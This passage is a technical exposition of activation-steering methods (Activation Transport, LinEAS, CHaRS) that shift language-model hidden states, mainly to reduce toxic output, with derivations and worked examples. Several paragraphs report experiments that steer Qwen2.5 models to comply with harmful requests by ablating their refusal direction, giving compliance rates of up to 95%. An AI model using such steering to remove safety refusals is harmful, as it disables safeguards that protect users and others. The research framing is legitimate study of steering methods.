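The full matrix $A$ has as many separate entries as a full covariance matrix, which is millions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating $A$. Its method, Activation Transport (AcT), gives each coordinate its own one-dimensional map and ignores how the coordinates vary together. One version, Linear-AcT, needs two numbers per coordinate, or 4,608 for a layer of this size.

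One-dimensional optimal transport simply keeps the values in order. The smallest source value goes to the smallest target value, the median goes to the median, and so on. This map is exact, but storing a separate curve for every coordinate would take a lot of memory, so Linear-AcT approximates each curve with a straight line.

To fit the line, they run $n$ source texts and $n$ target texts through the model and average each text's activations over its tokens. For one coordinate, this gives source values $a$ and target values $b$. They sort both lists, pair the values by rank, and choose the line $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$ that minimizes the squared error across the pairs. The solution is

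$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)(b_{(i)}-m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)^2},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega m_a,$$

where $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest source value, $b_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest target value, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two means. The formula in their 2024 preprint has the target's sum of squares in the denominator, which doesn't minimize this error.

For example, take the source values 0, 1 and −1 and the target values 5, 1 and 3. Sorting both sets gives the pairs (−1, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 5). The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 2, so $\omega=2$ and $\beta=3$, which gives the map $3+2x$ again.

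Toxic and non-toxic comments don't come in pairs, so the method pairs them by rank in each coordinate. A comment's rank can differ between coordinates, so its partner can too. The slope $\omega$ equals the ratio of the standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. It therefore matches the Gaussian slope if the distributions differ only in location and scale, and is smaller if their shapes differ.

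Mean-AcT fixes $\omega$ at 1 and adds $m_b-m_a$ to each coordinate, so it adds the vector $\Delta$. Rodríguez and colleagues rescale as well as shift because they found that many of Gemma's activations had different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences.

### Strength, range and order of fitting

At strength $\alpha$, AcT moves each activation part of the way along its map:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,T(x)=x+\alpha\,\big(T(x)-x\big).$$

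Strength 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and strength 1 applies the full transport. Rodríguez and colleagues present this bounded scale as an advantage over methods that multiply a vector by an arbitrary number. For Mean-AcT, though, the formula reduces to $x+\alpha\Delta$, so strength has the same effect as in DiM.

The strength scale works better for Linear-AcT than for Mean-AcT. One experiment used both methods to steer Gemma-2-2B toward seven concepts, such as football and clouds, and used another model to check whether each concept appeared in the text. Linear-AcT was most effective at a strength of about 1, where the median across concepts was 87% of sentences containing the concept. Mean-AcT was most effective at about 2.5. This suggests that rescaling brings the map closer to the full transport, at least when steering adds a concept.

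When AcT removes a trait, it changes only values within the range seen in the source data, because a line fitted on a few hundred texts may be wrong outside that range. On Gemma, perplexity was higher without this limit. But the limit makes the map jump at the edge of the range. If the largest source value were 2, the map $3+2x$ would send 2 to 7 but leave 2.1 unchanged.

AcT edits many layers, and the edit at one layer changes what the next layer receives. If researchers fitted every map on the unedited model, later maps would correct differences that earlier ones had already reduced, and the combined edit could overshoot. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the maps one layer at a time, in order, rerunning the texts with all earlier maps applied before fitting each new one.

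Sequential fitting had a small measured benefit. When Linear-AcT edited the outputs of Gemma's normalization steps, 0.56% of continuations were toxic with sequential fitting and 0.65% without it. On Llama-3-8B, the shares were 1.35% and 1.38%. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations across runs, so the argument for sequential fitting is stronger than the experimental evidence for it.

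### Results on toxicity and truthfulness

To measure toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues had the models continue 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. A model answers correctly if it assigns the highest probability to the true option. For each method, they report results from the type of layer that worked best. Both forms of AcT performed best at strength 1.

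| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity of continuations | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 6.68 | 21.1% |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 7.59 | 25.1% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 7.99 | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80% | 5.68 | 25.5% |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 6.36 | 32.9% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.28 | 33.2% |

In the toxicity test, Linear-AcT made toxic continuations 7.5 times rarer on Gemma and 4.3 times rarer on Llama, while MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. The strongest earlier method tested, a vector derived from a linear classifier, left toxicity at 0.74% on Gemma and 1.60% on Llama, and its best strength was 8 on Gemma but 3 on Llama.

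Rescaling contributed little. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT left almost the same toxicity on both models, and Linear-AcT's continuations had higher perplexity on Gemma. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT scored higher than Mean-AcT by 0.9 points on Gemma and 0.3 points on Llama. Most of the improvement therefore came from shifting the means across many layers, which is DiM applied repeatedly.

The token pooling method affected the results more. With Linear-AcT maps fitted on averages over tokens, Gemma's toxicity was 0.70% and its MMLU score was 51.9. Fitting the maps on last tokens instead reduced toxicity to 0.47% but also lowered the MMLU score to 48.5. Rodríguez and colleagues chose averages for the better trade-off.

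They state that using linear transport and treating activations independently are simplifications to save computation and memory, and that the samples limit the quality of the maps. They consider linear maps suitable because most of the activation distributions they examined had one peak. Distributions with several peaks would need non-linear maps, which they leave for future work.

Single peaks in individual coordinates don't rule out clusters in the full space, though. Two clusters can be 10 units apart along a direction that involves all 2,304 of Gemma's coordinates equally, which leaves a gap of only $10/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.2$ units in each coordinate. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, the coordinates will still each show a single peak.

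Coordinate-wise maps also fail on the two-cluster example, which the full affine map nearly solves. The source and target have the same distribution of horizontal positions, so the horizontal map changes nothing. The vertical map depends only on a point's height, and both source centroids have height 0. Linear-AcT therefore moves both centroids up by 2, exactly as DiM does, so the small cluster still moves in the wrong direction.

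### Fitting all layers together

AcT fits each layer's map without considering its effect on later layers, even when it fits the maps sequentially. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which trains all the maps together. The maps have the same form as in Linear-AcT, with one slope and one shift per coordinate. To compute the training loss, LinEAS separately sorts each coordinate's steered source activations and its target activations from the unedited model. It then averages the squared differences between values of the same rank and sums the results over all coordinates and layers. This loss is a sum of squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. Gradient descent adjusts every slope and shift together, so the loss at later layers also affects the earlier maps.

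The comparison covered four models and used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for fitting. On Gemma-2-2B, 4.0% of continuations were toxic without steering, 1.6% with Linear-AcT and 0.73% with LinEAS. On a harder set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the shares were 13.4%, 7.8% and 4.0%. LinEAS had a smaller advantage on two Qwen models. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT was slightly better, with 2.2% against 2.3%.

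The comparison on Gemma doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because each method edited the type of layer where it worked best. LinEAS had twice as many parameters as Linear-AcT in this comparison. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.5 with LinEAS and 14.8 with Linear-AcT. Fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

Joint training also allows a penalty that leaves most activations unchanged. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues edited only about 1% of the activations and got a similar reduction in toxicity, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. This suggests that much of a dense edit is unnecessary. However, the loss still compares one coordinate at a time, so within a layer it doesn't measure whether the right values occur together in the same hidden state.

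## How does CHaRS choose a push for each input?

CHaRS divides the source set and the target set into clusters and pairs them with a transport plan, which gives each source cluster its own displacement. During generation, it pushes each hidden state by a weighted average of these displacements, giving more weight to clusters closer to that state. Abdullaev and colleagues derive the method from optimal transport between Gaussian mixtures, then simplify it so that it can run on vectors with thousands of coordinates.

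### Transport between Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussians, which are its components. To draw a point from one, we first pick component $i$ with probability $p_i$ and then draw from that component's Gaussian. CHaRS models both sets this way:

$$\text{source: }\sum_i p_i\,\mathcal N(\mu_i,\Sigma_i),\qquad \text{target: }\sum_j q_j\,\mathcal N(\nu_j,\Gamma_j),$$

where $\Sigma_i$ and $\Gamma_j$ are the components' covariances. As *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) explains, a mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution with finite variance as closely as we like.

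The optimal map between two single Gaussians has an explicit formula, but the optimal map between two Gaussian mixtures generally doesn't. *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Delon and Desolneux, 2019) shows that the optimal plan between two mixtures is usually not a Gaussian mixture itself. If the source has a density, the optimal plan sends each point $x$ to a single destination $T(x)$. A finite Gaussian mixture can describe this plan only if $T$ is affine, which is impossible when no affine map turns the source into the target. In one of the paper's examples, the source is a standard normal distribution on a line and the target puts half its mass at −1 and half at 1. The optimal map sends negative numbers to −1 and positive numbers to 1. Halfway through the move, the distribution has a gap around zero, which no mixture of ordinary Gaussians has.

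Delon and Desolneux therefore allow only plans that are Gaussian mixtures. The lowest cost among these plans is the squared Mixture Wasserstein distance, and they prove that it equals

$$MW_2^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,W_2^2\big(\mathcal N(\mu_i,\Sigma_i),\,\mathcal N(\nu_j,\Gamma_j)\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that a mixture can be broken into distinct Gaussians in only one way. In each component of the plan, the starting points form a Gaussian that must be one of the source components, and the destinations form a Gaussian that must be one of the target components. Each component of the plan therefore moves mass from one source component to one target component. The affine map between the two Gaussians does this with the lowest transport cost, which has a formula. This leaves only the table of masses $\pi_{ij}$ to choose.

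With $k$ components on each side, the table has $k^2$ entries, regardless of the dimension of the hidden states. At least one optimal plan has at most $2k-1$ nonzero entries. With 32 clusters on each side, that is at most 63 of the 1,024 pairs.

The restriction increases the transport distance. In the example on the line, the unrestricted squared distance is about 0.40, but $MW_2^2$ is 2. A mixture can't cut the bell curve at zero, so the restricted plan sends half the mass from every part of the curve to each point. Delon and Desolneux also prove an upper limit on how far $MW_2$ can exceed $W_2$, based on the variance within the components. The limit is useful for tight clusters in a few dimensions, but it grows with the number of coordinates. If every component had variance 1 in each of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 coordinates, the limit would be about 136, so it guarantees little for hidden states.

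In the two-cluster example, if all four clusters have the same covariance, the transport costs and the best table are the same as when each cluster was a single point, so $MW_2^2$ is 16.

### From a plan to a map

A plan can send one hidden state to several places, but the steering code needs a single new position. Barycentric projection uses the average destination:

$$\hat T(x)=\mathbb E_\pi[\,y\mid x\,].$$

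Of all the single positions it could choose, this one has the smallest expected squared distance to the destinations in the plan.

With mixtures, there are two things to average over. We don't know which source component $x$ came from, and each source component can go to several target components. The map is therefore

$$\hat T(x)=\sum_{i,j}P(i\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{ij}}{p_i}\,T_{ij}(x),\qquad P(i\mid x)=\frac{p_i\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)}{\sum_l p_l\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)}.$$

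$P(i\mid x)$ is the posterior probability that $x$, given its position, came from component $i$. The fraction $\pi_{ij}/p_i$ is the share of component $i$'s mass that goes to target component $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the affine map between those two Gaussians.

Averaging works badly when the plan splits a cluster between distant destinations. Suppose again that the target occupancies are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The best plan then sends four fifths of the large source cluster to $(0,4)$ and one fifth to $(10,-4)$. The projection sends that cluster's centroid to $(2,\,2.4)$, about 2.6 units from the nearest target centroid. The source mean still lands on the target mean, but the moved points are less spread out than the target. Abdullaev and colleagues note that the projection is close to the optimal map when each point's destinations vary little.

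### The algorithm

CHaRS uses a simpler version of the map above, because the original would need a full covariance for every cluster. This version has five steps, and the first four run once, before generation.

1. Run k-means on each set to get the centroids $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ and the occupancies $p_i$ and $q_j$.
2. Compute the cost of each pair of clusters, $C_{ij}=\|\mu_i-\nu_j\|^2$.
3. Find the entropic plan, the table $\pi$ that minimizes
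$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij},$$
with rows that add up to $p_i$ and columns that add up to $q_j$.
4. Compute each source cluster's displacement, the vector from its centroid to its average destination:
$$D_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\nu_j-\mu_i .$$
5. For each hidden state $x$ during generation, multiply each source cluster's occupancy $p_i$ by a kernel weight $s_i(x)$. Divide these products by their total to get the routing weights $w_i(x)$, which add up to 1. Then compute the push,
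$$d(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,D_i,$$
and replace $x$ with $x+\alpha\,d(x)$.

The kernel weight $s_i(x)$ measures how close $x$ is to source cluster $i$. In Makarov's notation, it is

$$s_i(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-\mu_i\|^2}{\sigma\,h(x)}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth and $h(x)$ is the median squared distance from $x$ to the source centroids. This is the scaling in the released code, which differs from the formula in the CHaRS paper.

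The clusters can be built with any of the pooling methods. Abdullaev and colleagues used last-token states for refusal. Their paper doesn't give the settings for toxicity, so Makarov took them from the code, which uses four clusters of activations averaged over each text. In both cases, the push applies to every token, including tokens unlike those used to build the clusters.

### Finding the plan

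The second term in step 3 rewards plans that spread mass over many pairs, and the regularizer $\varepsilon$ sets its weight. Researchers often use this term to solve large transport problems faster. Here, the table is small enough for an exact solver, so speed isn't a strong reason to include it. Abdullaev and colleagues say the term gives smoother matches between clusters and makes the calculation numerically stable.

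The entropic plan always has the form

$$\pi_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,v_j,$$

so the only unknowns are one multiplier $u_i$ per row and one multiplier $v_j$ per column. Sinkhorn iterations find them by correcting the rows and the columns in turn. The algorithm starts with every multiplier at 1 and chooses $u$ so that the rows have the right sums. It then chooses $v$ so that the columns do, which slightly upsets the rows. It repeats both corrections until $v$ stops changing noticeably.

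The code's default sets $\varepsilon$ to the median of the costs, which is 66 in the two-cluster example, where near pairs cost 16 and far pairs cost 116. The exponential factor is then 0.785 for near pairs and 0.172 for far pairs. After one round of corrections, the columns are right, but the rows add up to 0.798 and 0.202 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. After two rounds they add up to 0.767 and 0.233, and after five they are within 0.001 of the correct values. The final plan is approximately

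| | To $\nu_1=(0,4)$ | To $\nu_2=(10,-4)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $\mu_1=(0,0)$ | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| From $\mu_2=(10,0)$ | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

We can check it without running the iterations. In any plan of this form, the multipliers cancel in the ratio $\pi_{11}\pi_{22}/(\pi_{12}\pi_{21})$, which leaves $e^{(116+116-16-16)/66}\approx 20.7$. If $t$ is the mass sent to each far cluster, then $(0.75-t)(0.25-t)=20.7\,t^2$, so $t\approx0.075$.

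Makarov writes the regularizer as a multiple $c$ of the median cost, so that values of $c$ are comparable across layers and models. The default is $c=1$. At $c=0.01$, the mass sent to the far clusters in this example is practically zero, but the exponential factor for a pair with the median cost is $e^{-100}$, which is below the normal range of single-precision numbers. Makarov therefore does the iterations with logarithms. A very large $c$ makes the costs irrelevant, and each source cluster's mass is split among all target clusters in proportion to their occupancies.

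The next table shows the displacements for three plans. The last two columns give the distance from each cluster's average destination to the target centroid it should reach.

| Plan | $D_1$ (large cluster) | $D_2$ (small cluster) | Large cluster's miss | Small cluster's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | 0 | 0 |
| Regularizer at the median cost | (1.01, 3.20) | (−3.02, −1.59) | 1.3 | 3.9 |
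| Fully blurred | (2.5, 2) | (−7.5, 2) | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The sharp plan moves each cluster to its target. The plan at the median cost sends 30% of the small cluster's mass to the wrong target cluster, but only 10% of the large one's. The small cluster's average destination is 3.9 units from its target, barely closer than its starting distance of 4 units. The fully blurred plan sends both clusters to the target mean, $(2.5,\,2)$, where there is no target cluster. For all three plans, the average displacement weighted by occupancy is still DiM's $(0,2)$, so blurring changes only how that displacement is divided between the clusters.

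Blurring can be stronger in real activations than in this example, where the transport cost of a far pair is about seven times that of a near pair. If all the costs were within 25% of their median, then at $c=1$ the ratio that equals 20.7 here would be at most $e\approx2.7$ for any four clusters, so even clear nearest neighbours would get little preference. In Makarov's measurements with 32 clusters, changing the regularizer raised the effective number of target clusters per source cluster from about 2 to about 25.

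Abdullaev and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of matching clusters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One pairs each source cluster with the nearest target cluster, and the other spreads each source cluster evenly across the target clusters. With five clusters, the model complied with 95% of harmful requests under the transport plan, 77% under nearest-neighbour matching and 42% under uniform matching. Plain DiM, which uses a single vector, reached 91%, so clustering with a bad plan can do much worse than not clustering.

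The advantage over nearest neighbours is less certain. Abdullaev and colleagues compared the methods at five clusters because that number was best for the transport plan. When each method used its own best number, nearest-neighbour matching reached 94%, leaving a gap of one request out of the 104 tested. In the two-cluster example, both methods give identical displacements. They differ when several source clusters have the same nearest target cluster, because a transport plan must also assign weight to the other target clusters.

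### From displacements to a push

The CHaRS paper writes the push as a sum over all pairs of clusters:

$$d(x)=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\pi_{ij}\,s_i(x)}{\sum_{l,m}\pi_{lm}\,s_l(x)}\,(\nu_j-\mu_i).$$

This is the same push as in step 5. The row sums of the plan are the occupancies, so the denominator equals $\sum_l p_l s_l(x)$. The kernel weight doesn't depend on $j$, so we can do the sum over target clusters first:

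$$\sum_j\pi_{ij}(\nu_j-\mu_i)=\sum_j\pi_{ij}\nu_j-p_i\mu_i=p_iD_i .$$

Putting both back into the formula gives

$$d(x)=\sum_i\frac{p_i\,s_i(x)}{\sum_l p_l\,s_l(x)}\,D_i=\sum_i w_i(x)\,D_i .$$

The code therefore needs to store only $k$ displacements instead of $k^2$ shifts. The formula also gives larger clusters more weight than smaller ones at the same distance, a choice Makarov calls occupancy weighting.

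Every allowed plan has row sums equal to the occupancies, however large the regularizer is. Abdullaev and colleagues instead say that the row sums replace the cluster sizes with a prior that takes transport into account, because poorly matched clusters send out little mass when the constraints are soft. The constraints in their problem aren't soft, so the row sums can differ from the occupancies only if the iterations stop early, and that difference is numerical error. Making poorly matched clusters send out less mass would require a transport problem that doesn't force all the mass to move.

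To see the routing at work, take a token at $x=(2,0)$, near the large cluster. Its squared distances to the source centroids are 4 and 64. Makarov's code uses the lower of the two middle values as the median when the number of clusters is even, which with two clusters would always be the nearest distance. The example uses the ordinary median instead, so $h(x)=34$. At bandwidth 1,

$$s_1=e^{-4/34}\approx0.889,\qquad s_2=e^{-64/34}\approx0.152 .$$

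Multiplying by the occupancies gives 0.667 and 0.038, and dividing by their sum gives routing weights of 0.946 and 0.054. With the sharp plan, the push is

$$d(x)=0.946\,(0,4)+0.054\,(0,-4)\approx(0,\,3.57).$$

DiM would push the same token by $(0,2)$, half of what its cluster needs. CHaRS pushes it by about $(0.79,\,2.94)$ with the regularizer at the median cost, and by about $(1.96,\,2)$ with the fully blurred plan. A token at $(5,0)$, halfway between the two source centroids, has equal kernel weights, so every plan gives it the same push as DiM.

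For directional ablation, CHaRS uses the direction of $d(x)$ instead of that of $\Delta$. Abdullaev and colleagues fit the clusters at one layer but apply this edit at every layer. A single direction has this mismatch too, but CHaRS also relies on distances to the centroids, which may be uninformative at layers far from the one used for fitting. For toxicity, the researchers instead fit new clusters and a new plan at each layer, in order, as in sequential AcT.

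CHaRS adds little computation, since each token requires only $k$ distances and a weighted sum. On one H100 GPU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processed about 5,490 tokens per second on harmless prompts with either DiM or CHaRS. On harmful prompts, CHaRS was about 2% slower than DiM.

### What the simplifications give up

**Equal covariances.** Abdullaev and colleagues assume that the two clusters in each matched pair have equal covariances. Each map $T_{ij}$ is then the shift $x+\nu_j-\mu_i$, and the cost of each pair is the squared distance between the centroids. Because an entropic plan matches every source cluster with every target cluster to some degree, the assumption requires all clusters in both sets to have the same covariance. CHaRS therefore can't correct differences in shape within clusters. With one cluster, it reduces to DiM, which Abdullaev and colleagues describe as a special case,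 rather than to the affine map between two Gaussians.

The researchers also tested a version with a separate variance for each coordinate in each cluster. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five clusters, compliance was 87% with this version and 95% with the simpler method. They suggest that there may have been too little data to estimate the variances. This is plausible for five clusters, which average 83 harmful requests each. But with one cluster, the extra variances also lowered compliance, from 91% to 86%, even though each was estimated from more than 400 examples. Lack of data is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

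CHaRS finds clusters with k-means instead of fitting a Gaussian mixture. The standard algorithm for fitting a mixture, expectation-maximization, estimates the covariances and lets a point belong partly to several components. K-means does neither, and it favours round clusters of similar width. When clusters overlap, it also places the centroids too far apart. For example, if points on a line come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, k-means with plenty of data splits them at zero and puts the centroids at about −1.17 and 1.17. If both means were zero, there would be no clusters, but k-means would still put the centroids at about −0.80 and 0.80, and the displacements would correct differences between regions that k-means created.

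**Kernel weights instead of posterior probabilities.** If every cluster were round with variance $s^2$ in each coordinate, the posterior probabilities would have the same form as the routing weights, with $2s^2$ in place of $\sigma\,h(x)$. In high dimensions, these probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, because small differences add up over thousands of coordinates. Abdullaev and colleagues use the median distance to keep the routing weights from becoming this extreme. The weights therefore don't estimate which cluster a hidden state belongs to, and they can remain spread across several clusters even when it clearly belongs to one.

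This makes the push inaccurate for the small cluster in the running example. A token exactly at its centroid, $(10,0)$, needs the push $(0,-4)$. If the clusters have variance 1, the posterior probability that the token belongs to the small cluster is almost 1. But at bandwidth 1, its routing weight for that cluster is only 0.71, because the large cluster has three times the occupancy. With the sharp plan, the push is about $(0,-1.69)$, less than half of what the token needs. If the regularizer is also set to the median cost, the push is about $(-1.86,\,-0.21)$, which leaves the token 4.2 units from its target, slightly further than with no push. DiM's single vector would do worse, leaving it 6 units away. A bandwidth of 0.1 with the sharp plan would give almost exactly the right push.

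The regularizer, the equal-covariance assumption and the kernel each change the original map, so the derivation explains the form of the CHaRS formula but doesn't prove that the final map turns the source distribution into the target. Experiments are needed to test whether the simplified map steers well.

### CHaRS-PCT: keeping only the main components

CHaRS with Principal Component Thresholding, or CHaRS-PCT, removes some of the variation between pushes. It starts from all the pairwise shifts $v_{ij}=\nu_j-\mu_i$, weighted by the masses $\pi_{ij}$. Their weighted mean is $\Delta$, and their covariance is

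$$\Sigma_v=\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,(v_{ij}-\Delta)(v_{ij}-\Delta)^\top .$$

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ in order of how much the shifts vary along them. The push of CHaRS is then exactly

$$d(x)=\Delta+\sum_r a_r(x)\,u_r,\qquad a_r(x)=u_r^\top\big(d(x)-\Delta\big).$$

CHaRS-PCT keeps only the first $L$ terms of the sum. With $L=0$ it is DiM, and with all the terms it is CHaRS.

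There are never more than $2k-2$ terms, even with thousands of coordinates. Subtracting the mean from a pairwise shift gives

$$v_{ij}-\Delta=(\nu_j-m_T)-(\mu_i-m_S).$$

The $k$ vectors $\mu_i-m_S$ have an occupancy-weighted sum of zero, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions. The same is true of the vectors $\nu_j-m_T$. Every centred shift therefore lies in a space of at most $2(k-1)$ dimensions, which is 18 for ten clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues plotted the explained variance for three models and found that a few components accounted for most of it. They note that in one plot the first $2(k-1)$ components explain all the variance, which is consistent with the limit.

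Dropping components can remove noise from estimating the centroids. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest that this may be why CHaRS-PCT sometimes performs better than CHaRS when the method edits many layers in sequence. Dropping components doesn't reduce the computation needed for routing, because the coefficients $a_r(x)$ still depend on the distances to all the source centroids.

However, a component that explains much of the variance in the pairwise shifts may have little effect on the pushes. CHaRS averages the shifts from each source cluster over its target clusters, which cancels some of the variation and leaves only the variation between the displacements $D_i$. Their weighted mean is $\Delta$, so their differences from $\Delta$ span at most $k-1$ dimensions, half the limit for the pairwise shifts.

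This can matter a lot, as the two-cluster example shows. With the sharp plan, only the shifts $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$ have any mass, so the only component is the vertical direction, and keeping it preserves CHaRS exactly. With the regularizer at the median cost, there are two components. The first, approximately $(0.79,\,-0.61)$, explains 73% of the variance, but the displacements differ almost entirely along the second, $(0.61,\,0.79)$. If CHaRS-PCT keeps only the first, the push for the token at $(2,0)$ changes from $(0.79,\,2.94)$ to about $(0.04,\,1.97)$, which is nearly the same as DiM's push. Applying principal component analysis to the displacements, weighted by occupancy, would avoid this problem because it would rank the directions by the variation that remains after averaging.

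In the refusal experiments, Abdullaev and colleagues varied the number of components from 1 to 15 and found no clear relation with compliance. Some settings matched or outperformed CHaRS, but on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with directional ablation, some did worse than DiM. They conclude that the number of components, like the number of clusters, needs tuning.

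## When does a clustered map beat the global direction, and why?

A clustered map's displacements, weighted by occupancy, always average to $\Delta$. The map can therefore differ from DiM only for tokens whose routing weights differ from the occupancies. With the CHaRS code's default settings for toxicity, Makarov found that a token's distances to the source centroids are similar, so the routing weights stay close to the occupancies and the map steers much like DiM. Makarov then looked for settings that make the weights differ more from the occupancies, and found a map that leaves much less toxicity than DiM when steering is strong. It is still unclear why.

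### The selective map

Makarov calls it the selective map because its push depends strongly on the token. The table compares it with the CHaRS defaults and with the no-occupancy map, a control that helps explain the results.

| Setting | CHaRS code defaults | Selective map | No-occupancy map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points used for fitting | Text averages | Separate tokens | Separate tokens |
| Clusters on each side | 4 | 32 | 32 |
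| Regularizer, as a multiple $c$ of the median cost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Occupancies included in the routing weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The bandwidth has the largest effect on how much the push varies between tokens. At bandwidth $\sigma$, a cluster at the median distance from a token has kernel weight $e^{-1/\sigma}$, which is 0.37 at bandwidth 1 but about 1/22,000 at bandwidth 0.1. A small bandwidth therefore gives the nearest clusters most of the weight. In practice, the routing is less extreme than these numbers suggest, because a token's distances to the 32 centroids are often similar. A token's largest routing weight averages about a third, so most tokens still receive a blend of several displacements.

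Fitting on separate tokens also changes what the clusters represent. Most of the largest clusters on the toxic side contain function words, such as "the" and "of", and other frequent words. The clusters with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters. Tokens are thus grouped mainly by their role in a text. CHaRS was motivated by the idea that different kinds of toxic text, such as threats and insults, might need different steering, so the selective map's results are weak evidence for that idea.

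### How large is the gain?

Makarov ran the selective map and DiM on the same 3,000 toxic prompts, fitting both on the same tokens and applying both at the same layer. The table shows the mean toxicity remaining after each method, as scored by toxic-bert.

| Model | Strength | DiM | Selective map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 0.092 | 0.088 | −4% (not significant) |
| | 2 | 0.046 | 0.039 | −16% |
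| | 3 | 0.025 | 0.015 | −39% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 1 | 0.124 | 0.117 | −6% (not significant) |
| | 2 | 0.077 | 0.055 | −29% |
| | 3 | 0.050 | 0.020 | −61% |

At strength 3 on Gemma, the classifier rated 50 continuations as at least 50% likely to be toxic with DiM, and 26 with the selective map. On Granite, the number fell from 128 to 30. These are large relative reductions, but DiM had already removed most of the toxicity, so they affect about 1% of the prompts on Gemma and 3% on Granite.

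At equal strength, the selective map produces less fluent text than DiM, mostly on Granite, where its median perplexity is 17% higher at strength 3. At that strength, it also raises perplexity on harmless prompts by 25% on Gemma and 37% on Granite, compared with 23% and 28% for DiM.

Comparing the methods at matched toxicity reverses this result. DiM needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the selective map's toxicity at strength 3. The selective map's perplexity is then 7.2% lower than DiM's on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. When DiM matches the selective map's toxicity at strength 2, the selective map's perplexity is 3.4% lower on Gemma and 7.2% lower on Granite. All of these gains except the 3.4% remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. At strength 3, the selective map also produces less repetitive text than DiM at the same toxicity,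 so repetition doesn't explain the gains.

The selective map is therefore useful mainly for removing nearly all toxicity when some loss of fluency is acceptable, and it has no clear advantage for mild steering.

The selective map also does worse than DiM on some prompts, despite its average gain. At strength 2, it lowers toxicity by more than 0.05 relative to DiM on 5.9% of Gemma's prompts and raises it by more than 0.05 on 4.5%. On Granite, the shares are 10.2% and 7.0%. On the remaining prompts, the two methods differ by 0.05 or less. The gain is largest on prompts where the unsteered model writes very toxic text.

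In most of Makarov's sample continuations, the maps produce almost the same text up to a toxic word, which only the selective map replaces. For example, after a prompt that calls Ryan "a complete idiot", Gemma repeats the insult under DiM but writes "he's not a very good candidate" under the selective map. Makarov picked prompts on which the selective map did much better, so these examples don't show its typical effect.

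### How robust is it?

Makarov repeated the fit with two other k-means seeds. Across the three seeds, the selective map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than DiM on Gemma at strength 3, and 51% to 61% less on Granite. It also worked at an earlier and a later layer, except at Gemma's layer 6 at strength 3, where the gain was only 1%, compared with 15% at strength 2.

The gain also depends on the number of clusters. With 4 clusters instead of 32, the gain at strength 3 was 31% on Gemma and 18% on Granite. On Granite, the 4-cluster map left about as much toxicity as DiM at strength 2, and at strength 3 it was no more fluent than DiM at matched toxicity.

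Two classifiers trained on different data provide a check on toxic-bert's scores. One was trained on offensive tweets, and the other on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written text that focuses on implicit hate.

| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
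| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

The gain on Granite holds under both classifiers at both strengths. On Gemma, it holds under the offensive-language classifier only at strength 3, and ToxiGen's differences are in the same direction but aren't significant. Makarov suggests that the advantage may come largely from how the method handles profanity and slurs. This is consistent with the clusters, since those containing such words have the longest displacements.

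The fluency gain also depends on which judge measures toxicity. When Makarov matched toxicity using JEV, a commercial model that estimates whether a text is toxic, the perplexity advantage at strength 3 fell from 7.2% to 4.8% on Gemma and from 12.5% to 6.4% on Granite. The advantage was positive under every judge but wasn't always significant.

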